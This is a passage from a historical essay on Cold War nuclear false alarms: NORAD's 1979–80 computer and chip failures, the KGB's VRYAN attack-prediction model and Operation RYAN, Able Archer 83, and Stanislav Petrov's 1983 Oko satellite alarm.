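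Debris also became the official explanation for the Mount Hebo alarm, though it seemed doubtful at first. Two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that further investigation had made a falling Soviet object seem less probable, and that the software should have been able to tell such objects from missiles. A year later, Hart and Goldwater listed the cause as a rocket body close to the end of its orbit. It is unclear what settled the matter. The radar was an old model, which the Air Force's inspector general later classed as a failure without finding the main reason for its poor performance.

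### A simulated attack on live displays, 9 November 1979

Five weeks later, NORAD's screens showed a Soviet attack of 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. The same picture appeared at SAC and in the Pentagon, where the duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference.

Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, explained the episode to Carter in a memo that Odom passed on in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed contradictions. The display showed more than 200 missiles launched from submarines, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and had found none. The satellites were also working and had detected no launches. The conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes.

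By then NORAD had sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, states that bomber and missile forces also "went on full alert", but Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. Brown's account is probably right. He had a motive to play the incident down, but he was writing secretly to a president who could ask others.

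Staff were running a simulated attack to test NORAD's 427M computers when the simulation got into the live warning display, "inexplicably" in the words of the National Security Archive. Newspapers wrongly reported that someone had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, and PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* repeats the story. A tape of some kind does seem to have been involved, since the State Department's *TNF* (1979), a telegram to American diplomats at NATO, mentions a "test tape" whose contents had gone outside NORAD's headquarters. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of tests that investigators could not reproduce the failure. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

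In the wrong-tape incident, staff were testing on the live system because they had nowhere else to test. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. Practice data and live data therefore shared the same equipment, as they had at Moorestown during the Cuban missile crisis.

Brown assured Carter that the fault could not recur, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that less than four months later test data passed as real twice in two days. On 5 March the software at a new radar, not yet in service, treated a simulated target as real. On 6 March a switch at a satellite ground station in Australia was in the wrong position during a test. No forces reacted either time. The new rules had not stopped such mistakes,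 but they had made them much less dangerous. For the second test NORAD had given all users 72 hours' notice, fitted warning lights and kept a telephone line open between the sites, so everyone affected recognised the error at once.

### Brezhnev's protest

On 14 November the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, delivered a message to Carter from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Brezhnev called the false alarm "fraught with a tremendous danger" and wrote that "there should be no errors in such matters". He was most worried by press reports that neither Carter nor Brown had heard of the alarm at the time. Pentagon sources had told reporters this to show how lightly they had taken the warning.

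American officials disagreed about Brezhnev's motives. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, saw "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign" before NATO decided on new American missiles for Europe, and wanted a sharp reply. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, asked in a memo (State Department, 1979) whether news of a similar Soviet alarm would not worry Washington. He added that such alerts were not rare and that he found the "complacency" about them disturbing. He called the draft reply "gratuitously snotty" and proposed telling Brezhnev that his concern was understandable.

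Secretary of State Cyrus Vance approved the tougher version of the reply by accident, and it went out on 4 December. It called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and said that American forces were under reliable control. The Soviet government replied that it had raised the matter out of "profound and natural concern" and found the answer unsatisfactory. Shulman had the better argument, because although Brezhnev may well have wanted propaganda, the press had given him reason to worry, and the Americans could have explained that officers had not called the president because they had recognised the alarm as false.

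### A real launch, 15 March 1980

The next alarm began on the evening of 14 March, Washington time, when a Soviet submarine crew on exercise fired real missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. A sensor that has tracked a missile only briefly cannot determine exactly where it will land, so the computer draws a "threat fan" covering everywhere it might reach. One of these fans included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

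SAC changed its readiness at 9:30 p.m. Two minutes later the threat conference began and the president's airborne command post started to roll. The conference ended after five minutes, once the officers had established that the missiles were coming down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, thought the conference might have been unnecessary but was prudent. He wrote of two missiles, while Hart and Goldwater counted four.

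Independent confirmation would not have prevented this alarm, because a satellite and a radar would both have correctly detected a launch. The officers needed to know where the missiles were going, and they had to wait to find out. The GAO accepted that such an alarm could happen again because nobody can build a system to cover every exception.

### The zeros that became twos, May and June 1980

NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines to them were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A small computer called a multiplexer assembled them, and one of its chips began to fail, changing some zeros to twos at random. The digits 0 and 2 differ by a single bit in the usual computer codes, so an error in one bit could turn a 0 into a 2.

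The problem first appeared on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Nobody had time to act, and NORAD began looking for the cause.

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June SAC's screens showed two missiles from submarines, and 18 seconds later more, soon 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any. In less than two minutes SAC's controller nevertheless ordered the bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines. Brown's account to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), follows the alarm from there:

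- After six minutes SAC's display showed 2,020 long-range missiles, supposedly detected by BMEWS.
- After 12 minutes the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles from submarines, and soon 220 long-range missiles that had all, according to the screen, already landed. The duty officer called a display conference and then raised it to a Threat Assessment Conference.
- After 32 minutes the conference ended, and a minute later so did SAC's alert.

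The officers had good reason to doubt the data. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern a real attack would produce, and the command posts were being shown different attacks. Hart and Goldwater found that everyone had concluded within minutes that the data were false, and that the Pentagon officer had called the second conference mainly to make sure everybody knew.

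That conference still set off several military preparations. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off from Hawaii after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. It stayed in the air for several hours. The president's aircraft taxied into position, but the Pentagon told its crew to hold there, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated. Borning wrote that about 100 B-52 crews started their engines and that the alert was over in three minutes and 12 seconds, but Brown's timeline shows that it lasted half an hour.

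NORAD kept running the system in the same configuration, still connected to the other command posts, hoping the fault would recur. It had added a program to intercept further false messages. At 3:38 p.m. on 6 June the fault returned and the new program missed it. SAC's display showed 2,000 long-range missiles, and the bomber crews started their engines again. This time a display conference began within two minutes, and NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the data. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) reports that SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes and that the president's aircraft did not move. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

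The chip, which the press made famous for costing 46 cents, was almost certainly to blame, but the evidence was less clear than the headlines suggested. Investigators found tarnish on its pins, but several laboratories ruled that out as the cause. In July Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the chip fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

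The message design was a worse failure than the faulty chip. Chips wear out, and engineers in 1980 had long known how to make a computer detect that a message had changed. For example, the sender can divide the number in each message by 97 and attach the remainder, and the receiver can repeat the division. A count of 000 leaves a remainder of 0. If a fault in transmission changes the count to 200, the receiver gets a remainder of 6, which does not match the attached 0, and rejects the message. NORAD's messages carried no such check. Even a check would have missed the error if the chip had altered the count before the sender calculated the remainder, because the remainder would have matched the false count. NORAD therefore also had to compare what it sent with what its main computers had originally produced. Until June 1980 it could not see what it was sending, and its own screens, which received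 their data by another route, stayed clear throughout.

### The call that woke Brzezinski

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who served on Carter's national security staff and later ran the CIA. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report a launch of about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He did not wake his wife because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. He was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no attack. Gates blamed exercise tapes, so in 2012 the National Security Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979.

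The hour does not fit that date. A contemporary press report, NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), puts the November alarm in the morning, usually given as 10:50 a.m. in Washington. Kimball dates the call to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour better. The false displays that night also included 220 and 2,020 missiles, close to the numbers in the story. But the June alarm did not involve tapes, and the Pentagon's conference was over by 2:58 a.m.

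In documents that the National Security Archive published in 2020, Odom wrote of the June conference, "I monitored the call last night – eerie". If he was writing to Brzezinski, as he usually was, the remark is odd, because he is supposed to have telephoned Brzezinski three times during the conference. Brzezinski (1980) reported the alarm to Carter in *Missile Warning Incident* and did not mention being woken. Something like the call may have happened in June, but the account may give it the cause of the November alarm and perhaps some of the dread Odom felt on his own night in October. The account is therefore weak evidence of how near the United States came to retaliating.

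### Brown's case for "human safeguards"

On 7 June Brown privately told Carter that the failures "weaken further my confidence in the computer system" and that he considered the situation very serious. He wanted to be "brutally honest internally" while making repairs with as little publicity as possible. He also feared that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one.

Six days later, Brown (1980) suggested in *False Missile Alerts* how to answer the public's questions. Only a partly automatic system can collect the data in time, Brown wrote, because missiles fly so fast. Such a system will sometimes mislead, so the Pentagon had made people an integral part of it. SAC no longer kept armed bombers in the air and might lose them on the ground, so it had to start their engines on any warning, however doubtful. But starting the engines was reversible, and Brown saw "no chance"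 that anyone would take an irretrievable step on ambiguous computer information.

Much of the official account is persuasive, since officers caught every alarm and none came close to ordering a launch. But "no chance" goes beyond the evidence. If human checks failed one time in ten, officers would have had a 53% chance of catching all six alarms from October 1979 to June 1980. The word "ambiguous" also makes the claim too easy to defend. The June data looked like nonsense, and officers could compare them with sensors that the fault had not affected. A fault that showed a coherent attack on both displays, during a crisis when officers half expected one, would have been a harder test. The political scientist Scott Sagan and the former launch officer Bruce Blair later criticised the official account on related grounds.

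Brown's argument also covered only American officers. The Soviet Union could have noticed American bombers starting their engines and raised its own alert, which American officers would then have seen. Asked whether each side's alerts could prompt further alerts by the other in this way, the Pentagon's spokesman Thomas Ross answered, "I'm going to duck that question," according to Borning. Pentagon officials detected no rise in Soviet readiness on 3 June.

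### The inquiries and the repairs

Odom wanted an outside commission, arguing in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* that the Joint Chiefs and SAC "cannot be left to review the problems alone". He also wanted forces that could survive an attack, so that a president could choose when to respond rather than have to do so within NORAD's five or ten minutes. But when a White House adviser proposed a study of accidental nuclear war in July, Odom opposed it. He wrote in *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War* (1980) that it could lead to debates about weaknesses in the command system, "debates we cannot win".

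Congress investigated the false alarms, and Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded in October 1980 that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war and that people had corrected the machines' mistakes. However, they were concerned about an "air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the June data were false. They left open whether the same officers could have recognised a real attack that arrived while they were looking for a computer fault. They also complained that four Air Force commands shared responsibility for the warning system, and that the government bought the system's computers under the same rules as computers for payroll records.

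The GAO rejected the last point in May 1981, finding no link between the purchasing rules and the alarms. It blamed the alarms on faulty procedures and missing software checks. It traced the 427M's wider troubles to divided management and the compulsory WWMCCS machines, and urged the Pentagon to let NORAD choose its own computers. The auditors thought the danger had been greater than the senators did, writing that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". They did not explain how. They presumably had a Soviet reaction in mind, but it did not occur.

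NORAD made the most important repairs within months. A separate $16 million test centre opened outside the mountain in September 1980, so programmers no longer had to test on the live system. New programs checked each outgoing message against the original data, and a new display showed NORAD's staff what they were sending. The line-checking messages no longer looked like attack warnings, and any message that did report missiles set off an alarm at NORAD. After 3 June the command posts also kept a telephone line open at all times so that staff at one centre could immediately tell the others that a display was false. This arrangement was called "Voice Tell".

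SAC also changed its instructions. Its duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Under the new instructions, the officer in most circumstances first had to compare NORAD's display with data directly from the sensors. This check added some seconds, but it would have spared the crews both alerts in June.

The repairs dealt with the faults that had already appeared. In 1985 the GAO reported that false events were still occurring, that NORAD's computers and those of the other commands still processed data differently, and that modern equipment would not be ready before 1992.

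## 1979 to 1984: the Soviet computer model that was meant to predict an attack

In 1979 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, began running a computer model meant to predict an American attack before it was launched. Sensors could not confirm or refute such a prediction, though NORAD officers could use them to check a false alarm. The model measured how far the Soviet Union had fallen behind the United States, on the assumption that a large enough lead would tempt the Americans to strike first. In 1981 the KGB added Operation RYAN, a worldwide search for signs of war preparations, named after the Russian for "nuclear missile attack".

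Most of what is public about the model comes from one document, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990). The board read hundreds of papers and held more than 75 interviews. The report stayed secret until 2015, when the National Security Archive's *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* made it public after a 12-year effort. Censors blacked out many passages that would show who told the Americans what.

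### Why Moscow wanted a forecast

Soviet leaders had good reason to want more warning than their radars could give. The board estimated that the radars of the 1970s gave about 13 minutes' warning of American land-based missiles and between 5 and 15 minutes' warning of missiles from submarines. By 1983, new radars and satellites had raised these figures to about 30 minutes and a little over 15. Late that year NATO began to deploy the Pershing II, a fast and accurate American missile, in West Germany. The Soviets calculated that it cut their warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes, less than before the improvements. The leaders would have had to confer, agree and send an order in that time.

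The calculation was probably wrong. The Pershing II had a range of 1,800 kilometres and could not reach Moscow from its planned sites, but Warsaw Pact sources put its range at 2,500 kilometres.

Soviet forces were also easy to catch unprepared. No bombers stood ready on the runways, and only 15 to 18% of the missile submarines were normally at sea. The missiles in silos could be launched within minutes, but perhaps only three people in the country could give the order. Between November 1982 and March 1985 three Soviet leaders, Leonid Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, died in office after long illnesses. The fear of losing the leadership to a first strike also motivated the Perimeter system. Many senior officials remembered Hitler's surprise attack of 1941, and *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study by the historian Benjamin Fischer, counts that memory among the influences on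 RYAN.

### How the model scored the balance of power

The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s to measure what Soviet theorists called the correlation of forces, the overall balance of military, economic and political strength. The KGB told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that this balance had become too complicated to assess without a computer, and the Politburo approved the project.

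According to the advisory board, the model held 40,000 pieces of data about the two sides, each weighted by its importance. The designers reportedly chose the factors they thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered fresh data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The program combined all this into a single score, with American power fixed at 100.

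| Soviet score (United States = 100) | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The score the model had produced by 1984 |
| Below 40 | The KGB and the military would tell the leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security |

The KGB reportedly sent the Politburo a monthly report based on the model. Some KGB officers at first expected technical progress to raise the score, but it fell. By 1984 it was 15 points below the safe level and five points above the critical one.

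Because the score was relative, it would fall whenever the United States grew faster, even if the Soviet Union had lost nothing. It also measured only strength. KGB analysts had assumed before they entered any data that the Americans might attack if they were much stronger, so no amount of data could correct that assumption. There was some historical evidence against it, since the United States had held a far larger nuclear lead in the 1950s and had not attacked.

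Later accounts often change the numbers. In *Software Once Led Us to the Precipice of Nuclear War*, the entrepreneur Steve Blank gives 70 as the level that Soviet leaders considered stable and dates the score of 45 to 1983. The board says only "by 1984", which doesn't establish what the score was in November 1983, when the scare is supposed to have peaked. Blank also presents the model and the spying operation as one program called RYAN. The confusion is understandable, because American intelligence called both VRYAN.

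### What the model did to its readers

The evidence that the model existed is fairly good, though indirect. American agencies learned about it from a source's report in the spring of 1987. CIA analysts at first judged only that its existence was "likely" and that it might have contributed to the scare. In 1988 a joint estimate by the intelligence agencies called the information reliable and consistent. The board also accepted it, but had never seen the individual data elements.

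The model's influence on Soviet leaders is much less certain, and the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wrote that its extent was "not clear". The model apparently had no connection to military plans, and the board found no sign that the Politburo had prepared any action to follow from a particular score. The board's report does include a prediction that the Soviet Union would launch a preemptive attack within a few weeks of its score falling below 40, but censors removed the start of the sentence, which presumably named the person who made the prediction. Because that person is unknown, the prediction deserves little weight.

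The board nevertheless suspected that the model impressed the leadership. Almost all the top leaders had trained as engineers, and a program that reduced a confusing situation to one number might have appealed to them. This is plausible, but a guess about psychology. The board also believed the model would have shown that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces would deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed. This claim is weaker still, because the figure came from American simulations of a program that the Americans did not have.

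The Soviet fear of an attack also had causes unrelated to computers. In 1981 an American-led fleet of 83 ships evaded Soviet ocean surveillance on its way through northern waters, and American aircraft had been probing Soviet airspace. President Ronald Reagan was building new missiles that could destroy Soviet silos. The model probably made an existing fear look scientific rather than creating it. Similarly, a KGB estimate of world trends, prepared with a computer program in 1981, concluded that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War, a view many KGB officers had reached on their own.

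The score was dangerous in another way if the leaders believed it. According to the board's summary, the model was meant to warn when Soviet strength had declined so far that a *Soviet* preemptive attack might be justified. Soviet doctrine held that the side that launched a massed nuclear strike first gained an overwhelming advantage. A low score could therefore have been used to argue for waiting anxiously or for striking first, and using it to argue for a first strike would have destroyed crisis stability.

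### How Operation RYAN produced its own evidence

In May 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new American administration was actively preparing for war. He made military warning their first priority and set up a special institute to decide what they should look for. Its staff asked for more time, but Andropov wanted the first instructions by November. Some officers abroad blamed the haste for the poor quality of the instructions they received. *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013), a collection of documents published by the National Security Archive, includes KGB annual reports for 1981 and 1982 that confirm the operation from the Soviet side.

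The best account of how it worked in practice comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence and brought out copies of the instructions. Moscow asked for some sensible things, such as NATO's war plans and the readiness of American bases. It also wanted officers to watch the flow of gold on Wall Street, movements of jewellery and rare paintings, and activity at banks, post offices and slaughterhouses. Blank counts 292 indicators in all. The odder ones were based on the idea that a government about to start a war would store food and blood and that rich people would move their valuables.

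In February 1983 Moscow ordered its stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. None of the political officers in London who worked on these reports believed an attack was near, and two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They kept reporting because headquarters had asked for signs of an attack and an officer who sent none would look idle.

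KGB officers usually left their sources out of their reports and added little context, which removed the details that would have shown the information was harmless. In March 1984 the London station read in a British newspaper about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an American base in England. It sent the story to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance", a label it had not used for more than three years. Another officer sent an urgent message after listening to a BBC report. Headquarters singled out a report about a local campaign for blood donors for praise as especially interesting.

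Praise and reminders brought in more reports. Headquarters took these as confirmation and so asked for more. It also sent its London officers material from elsewhere to encourage them, and it described a NATO paper on improving communications in a crisis as another significant sign of preparations for a surprise attack. The advisory board called this a self-reinforcing cycle, in which the leaders' worry produced reports that increased their worry.

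A calculation with invented numbers shows how far such a cycle can move a careful analyst. Suppose that the analyst begins by putting the chance of an attack at one in a million, and believes that a suspicious report is twice as likely to arrive if the Americans are preparing for war as if they are not. By Bayes' rule each report then doubles the odds. After ten reports the odds have risen by a factor of

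$$2^{10}=1024$$

and the chance of an attack is about one in a thousand. But officers who have to report every fortnight will find ten items in either case. Each report should then multiply the odds by one, and the chance should still be one in a million.

An analyst who made this mistake would find a single alarm far more convincing, as in the crisis rather than the calm period of the earlier sensor example. Nobody has shown that KGB analysts reasoned with numbers in this way, but the effect does not depend on arithmetic. Soviet commanders had to judge such an alarm in September 1983, when a satellite system falsely reported American missiles.

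Reports from ten stations can also look like independent confirmation when all ten are answering the same questionnaire. This was a common-cause failure, and the shared fault was an instruction from Moscow.

The urgency faded in the second half of 1984, as the expected attack did not come and headquarters shifted its focus to American technology. When the acting head of the London station raised RYAN with a senior friend in Moscow in January 1985, the friend replied with a strong Russian expletive. The KGB continued the collection effort, which still ranked third among its priorities in 1989.

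### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staffs practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an annual exercise called Able Archer. It came at the end of Autumn Forge, a months-long series of manoeuvres in which the United States had flown 19,000 troops to Europe. The staffs tested new release procedures that year. In the exercise messages, imaginary forces moved from normal readiness through each stage of alert to general alert, whereas in previous years they had been at general alert from the start. Some American crews taxied aircraft out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

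A KGB analyst could have taken these things for signs of war. Soviet planners generally assumed that NATO would attack under cover of an exercise, much as they planned to do themselves. On 8 or 9 November Moscow told its stations in western Europe to report on a raised alert at American bases. According to Gordievsky, it wrongly informed them that the bases had gone on alert.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board lists the military measures that American intelligence later pieced together:

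- Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, with some aircraft at 30 minutes' readiness around the clock.
- From 4 to 10 November they suspended all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible available for combat.
- Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them.
- Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than in earlier years.

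The measures ended on 11 November, the last day of the exercise.

At the time, American officers saw only parts of this. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, learned that Soviet air units had raised their alert, but he recommended that American forces not raise theirs in response. He had heard nothing about RYAN or Soviet fears of a surprise attack, and the board concluded that the officers in charge had "acted correctly out of instinct, not informed guidance". If he had advised an alert, the KGB's officers in western Europe would have had a real one to report just when Moscow was asking about American bases.

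Perroots later found this unsettling. In January 1989, as he retired as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, he wrote to the board and the director of the CIA to complain that the agencies had never treated the scare properly.

### Whether Soviet leaders were afraid

In March 1984, Reagan asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or whether "all the huffing and puffing" was propaganda. No record of the answer has turned up.

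In May and August 1984, US intelligence agencies firmly told President Reagan that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent war. Their best argument was that the Soviet Union had raised the readiness only of selected air units in November 1983 and had not mobilised its forces as a whole. A government that expected a nuclear attack within days would surely have done more. They also pointed out that the Soviet government had an obvious reason to talk of war, since it was trying to turn western European voters against the Pershing II.

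The advisory board thought these judgements much too confident. It found that analysts had assumed units they had no information on had not changed their readiness, which may have made the alert look smaller than it was. It also doubted that the Americans would have detected deliberately quiet preparations. The agencies had admitted that they had not examined in detail how Moscow viewed recent NATO exercises.

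The board would have had analysts estimate how likely each explanation was to be right and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Propaganda might have looked like the likeliest explanation in 1984. But if the fear was real and the United States ignored it, a provocative exercise could have led to war, whereas taking propaganda seriously would have done little harm.

Some evidence of Soviet fear is hard to explain as pretence. The KGB gave its orders in secret, and in 1985 American analysts strongly doubted that it had meant them to leak. A Czechoslovak intelligence officer who worked with the KGB on RYAN separately told the Americans that his Soviet colleagues were obsessed with the parallel to 1941. The CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) concluded that "the war scare was for real". In June 1983 Andropov warned the American envoy Averell Harriman four times about nuclear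 war through miscalculation, and Harriman thought the worry was genuine. But a leader can fear miscalculation without sharing the fear behind RYAN, that the other side is planning an attack.

There is less evidence about November. Fischer found nothing from the Kremlin itself that confirmed a fear of imminent war, and several senior Soviet figures later said they had never heard of Able Archer. Jones replies that they knew the manoeuvres by other names. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a former head of the Soviet General Staff, did not remember Able Archer but recalled Autumn Forge as one of the most dangerous exercises. This explains why they did not recognise the name, but it does not show that they expected an attack that week.

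The historian Simon Miles, who has worked in the archives of former Warsaw Pact countries, argues that the near-war of November 1983 is largely a myth. Other sceptics have complained of an "echo chamber" in which writers repeat each other's claims based on the same scanty evidence. They have a point, since much of the story depends on Gordievsky and on an American report with its sources blacked out. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, thought that the Soviets might not have expected an attack in November but did believe the situation was very dangerous. Jones concludes that the Soviet rhetoric reflected fear but was also propaganda.

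Gates's version fits the evidence best. The KGB's leaders and part of the military feared an American first strike in these years, and Soviet air forces took precautions during the exercise. It is much less certain that the Politburo was close to ordering an attack, and no public evidence shows that the computer model brought it closer to doing so.

The newest full account, Michael Dobbs's *The Six Minute War* (October 2026), tells the story of 1983 in chronological order, as a contest between people and the algorithms that might have led them into war. According to the publisher's description, the Kremlin put "its nuclear forces on high alert" over the exercise, a stronger claim than the board's list of measures by air units in two countries.

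In his review *Unfriendly Exchange*, the nuclear weapons scholar Jeffrey Lewis (2026) calls Dobbs's book a fine one and praises the writing. He notes that Dobbs spends almost no time arguing with the sceptics. He cautions that a chronological account gives events an order that nobody experienced, because the Americans did not learn what had alarmed Moscow until months or years later. He suspects that there was a war scare, but only on the Soviet side, and finds this more unsettling than the Cuban missile crisis, when both governments at least knew that they were in danger.

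The public record of the scare has also shrunk, because the State Department removed documents about it from a volume of diplomatic papers that it had already published. The removal became public in November 2025.

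## September 1983: the Soviet satellite false alarm and Stanislav Petrov

Six weeks before Able Archer, on the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system called Oko ("eye") reported five American missiles that did not exist. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later became famous as "the man who saved the world". He was right about the alarm, but it is much less certain that war would have followed if he had reported the attack as real.

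### How Oko looked for missiles

The Oko satellites flew on long, narrow 12-hour orbits. Forden and colleagues put the low point at 1,200 kilometres and the high point at roughly 32,000. The second figure looks too small, because a 12-hour orbit with that low point has to reach about 39,000 kilometres. A satellite moves slowest near the top of its orbit, so once a day each one spent hours high over northern Europe before the next took its place. A full set of nine could watch the American missile fields continuously.

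Seen from above northern Europe, those fields lie at the edge of the earth's visible disc. The satellite therefore looked along the surface instead of down at it, and a rising missile soon appeared against black space. The sensors needed that background because they could detect a burning rocket motor against space but not against the earth, according to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002), by Pavel Podvig, a physicist who specializes in Russian nuclear forces. The shallow angle also helped to keep out sunlight reflected from low clouds, because the light had to pass through more of the lower atmosphere, which absorbed some of it.

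Oko sent its pictures to the ground almost unprocessed, whereas the American satellites did much of their filtering in orbit. A computer at Serpukhov-15, a control centre about 70 kilometres south-west of Moscow, decided whether a bright spot was a launch. The designers were particularly proud that a computer made this judgement instead of a person.

On 26 September the satellite Cosmos 1382 was on watch. Forden and colleagues calculated that a line from the satellite to Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, would have pointed at the sun just as the alarm went off. They think there were high clouds over the base. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the equinox the sun, the clouds and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted as mirrors. High clouds lie above most of the air that would have absorbed the light. One cloud after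 another lit up, and the computer counted each as a launch.

Forden and colleagues call this a guess, but it fits what the Soviet Union did next. In March 1984 it launched another satellite of the same generation into geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one spot on the earth. From over the Atlantic, it viewed the same missile fields from a different angle, so a reflection that caused a false signal in one satellite was unlikely to cause one in the other. Podvig attributes the alarm to software that could not handle reflected sunlight properly. The explanations are compatible, since the sunlight produced the signal and the software failed to reject it.

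### Why an unreliable system was on duty

Oko began limited operation in 1978 and went on combat duty in 1982, although its satellites and software still had problems. By Podvig's count, only seven of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried an explosive charge that destroyed it if it lost contact with the ground. Before the designers removed the charges in 1983, 11 of 31 satellites had blown up this way.

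The Soviet military was probably in a hurry because satellites promised an extra quarter of an hour's warning at a time when its leaders feared a surprise attack. The radar half of the system had also been running since 1979, so the satellites were the missing part of a plan approved years before. Petrov thought reputations mattered too. He later described the system's creators as famous academicians who had received "billions and billions in funding".

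A longer trial might not have exposed this fault, because it required the right kind of cloud and the sun stood behind the missile fields only at certain hours near an equinox. Many of the satellites had not lasted long enough for engineers to observe much of the natural background. Russian engineers later modified the hardware and software to filter out such events, using years of recorded observations that the designers had lacked in 1983.

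### The night at Serpukhov-15

Petrov was a 44-year-old engineer covering for a sick colleague. He had spent several weeks debugging the main computer, according to a case study by the London think tank Chatham House. Soon after midnight, a siren sounded and a wall panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH" in red. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) states that the system gave the report "high reliability". As the system reported further launches, the panel changed to "MISSILE ATTACK". Petrov's console showed the reliability as 3, the highest grade.

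That grade made Petrov suspicious, because he believed the system could not technically provide that much certainty in that night's conditions. An officer who knew less about the computer would probably have found a grade of 3 reassuring.

Petrov had little to check the alarm against. Chatham House writes that readings from other Oko satellites matched the first. If so, the sunlight explanation is harder to accept, because it depends on the exact position of one satellite, and satellites elsewhere should not have picked up the reflection. Perhaps Petrov was looking at several readings from the same satellite, or at results that had all passed through the same faulty program. Operators could also directly inspect pictures from small telescopes on the satellites, but nobody could confirm a launch by eye, which Chatham House attributes to poor weather.

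The radars had detected nothing either, and Petrov often gave this as a reason for doubt. It was a weak reason at first, because a real missile from Montana would have stayed below their horizon for about the first 15 minutes. The radars also had gaps that an attack of only five missiles might have passed through. Podvig (2003) writes in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* that they did not cover the approaches from the north and north-west, though a massive attack could not have avoided all of them.

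Petrov's best reason to doubt the alarm was that it showed only five missiles, all from one base. He had been trained to expect hundreds in an American first strike, because a smaller strike would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He also knew that Oko was new and had serious faults. Even so, he later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50, and he told the BBC in 2013 that he had never been sure.

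Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. In some versions he kept the alarm to himself, which is hard to believe because the computer automatically sent any launch alert up the chain of command. Forden and colleagues infer from his own account that the General Staff was already telephoning him for more information. The better-supported version is that he called his superiors and told them the alarm was false. He then had to wait until the missiles' expected arrival time had passed.

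General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, at first praised Petrov and promised him a reward. The investigators then reprimanded him for not keeping up the duty log during the alarm. Petrov believed that they wanted a scapegoat. He never received the reward, and said in 2004 that decorating him would have meant blaming someone else, above all the people who had built the system. The army moved him to a less sensitive post, and in 1984 he retired and went to work for the institute that had developed Oko. He denied the claim, sometimes made in Western articles, that he had been forced out. The public learned of the alarm only in the 1990s, through Votintsev's memoirs.

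### Whether he prevented a nuclear war

Petrov could not launch a missile or order anyone else to. His job was to judge whether the satellite data were valid and report to the headquarters of the warning system. Officers at three higher levels would then have assessed the alarm: that headquarters, the command of the Air Defence Forces, and the General Staff, which would have consulted the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov.

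Podvig therefore rejects the popular story. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he told Korducki. By his account, the leadership would at most have responded to a warning by issuing a preliminary command, which prepared the communication system to carry a launch order but launched nothing. It would have given the launch order only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Under that rule, the leadership would have recognized a false alarm within half an hour, because no warheads would have arrived.

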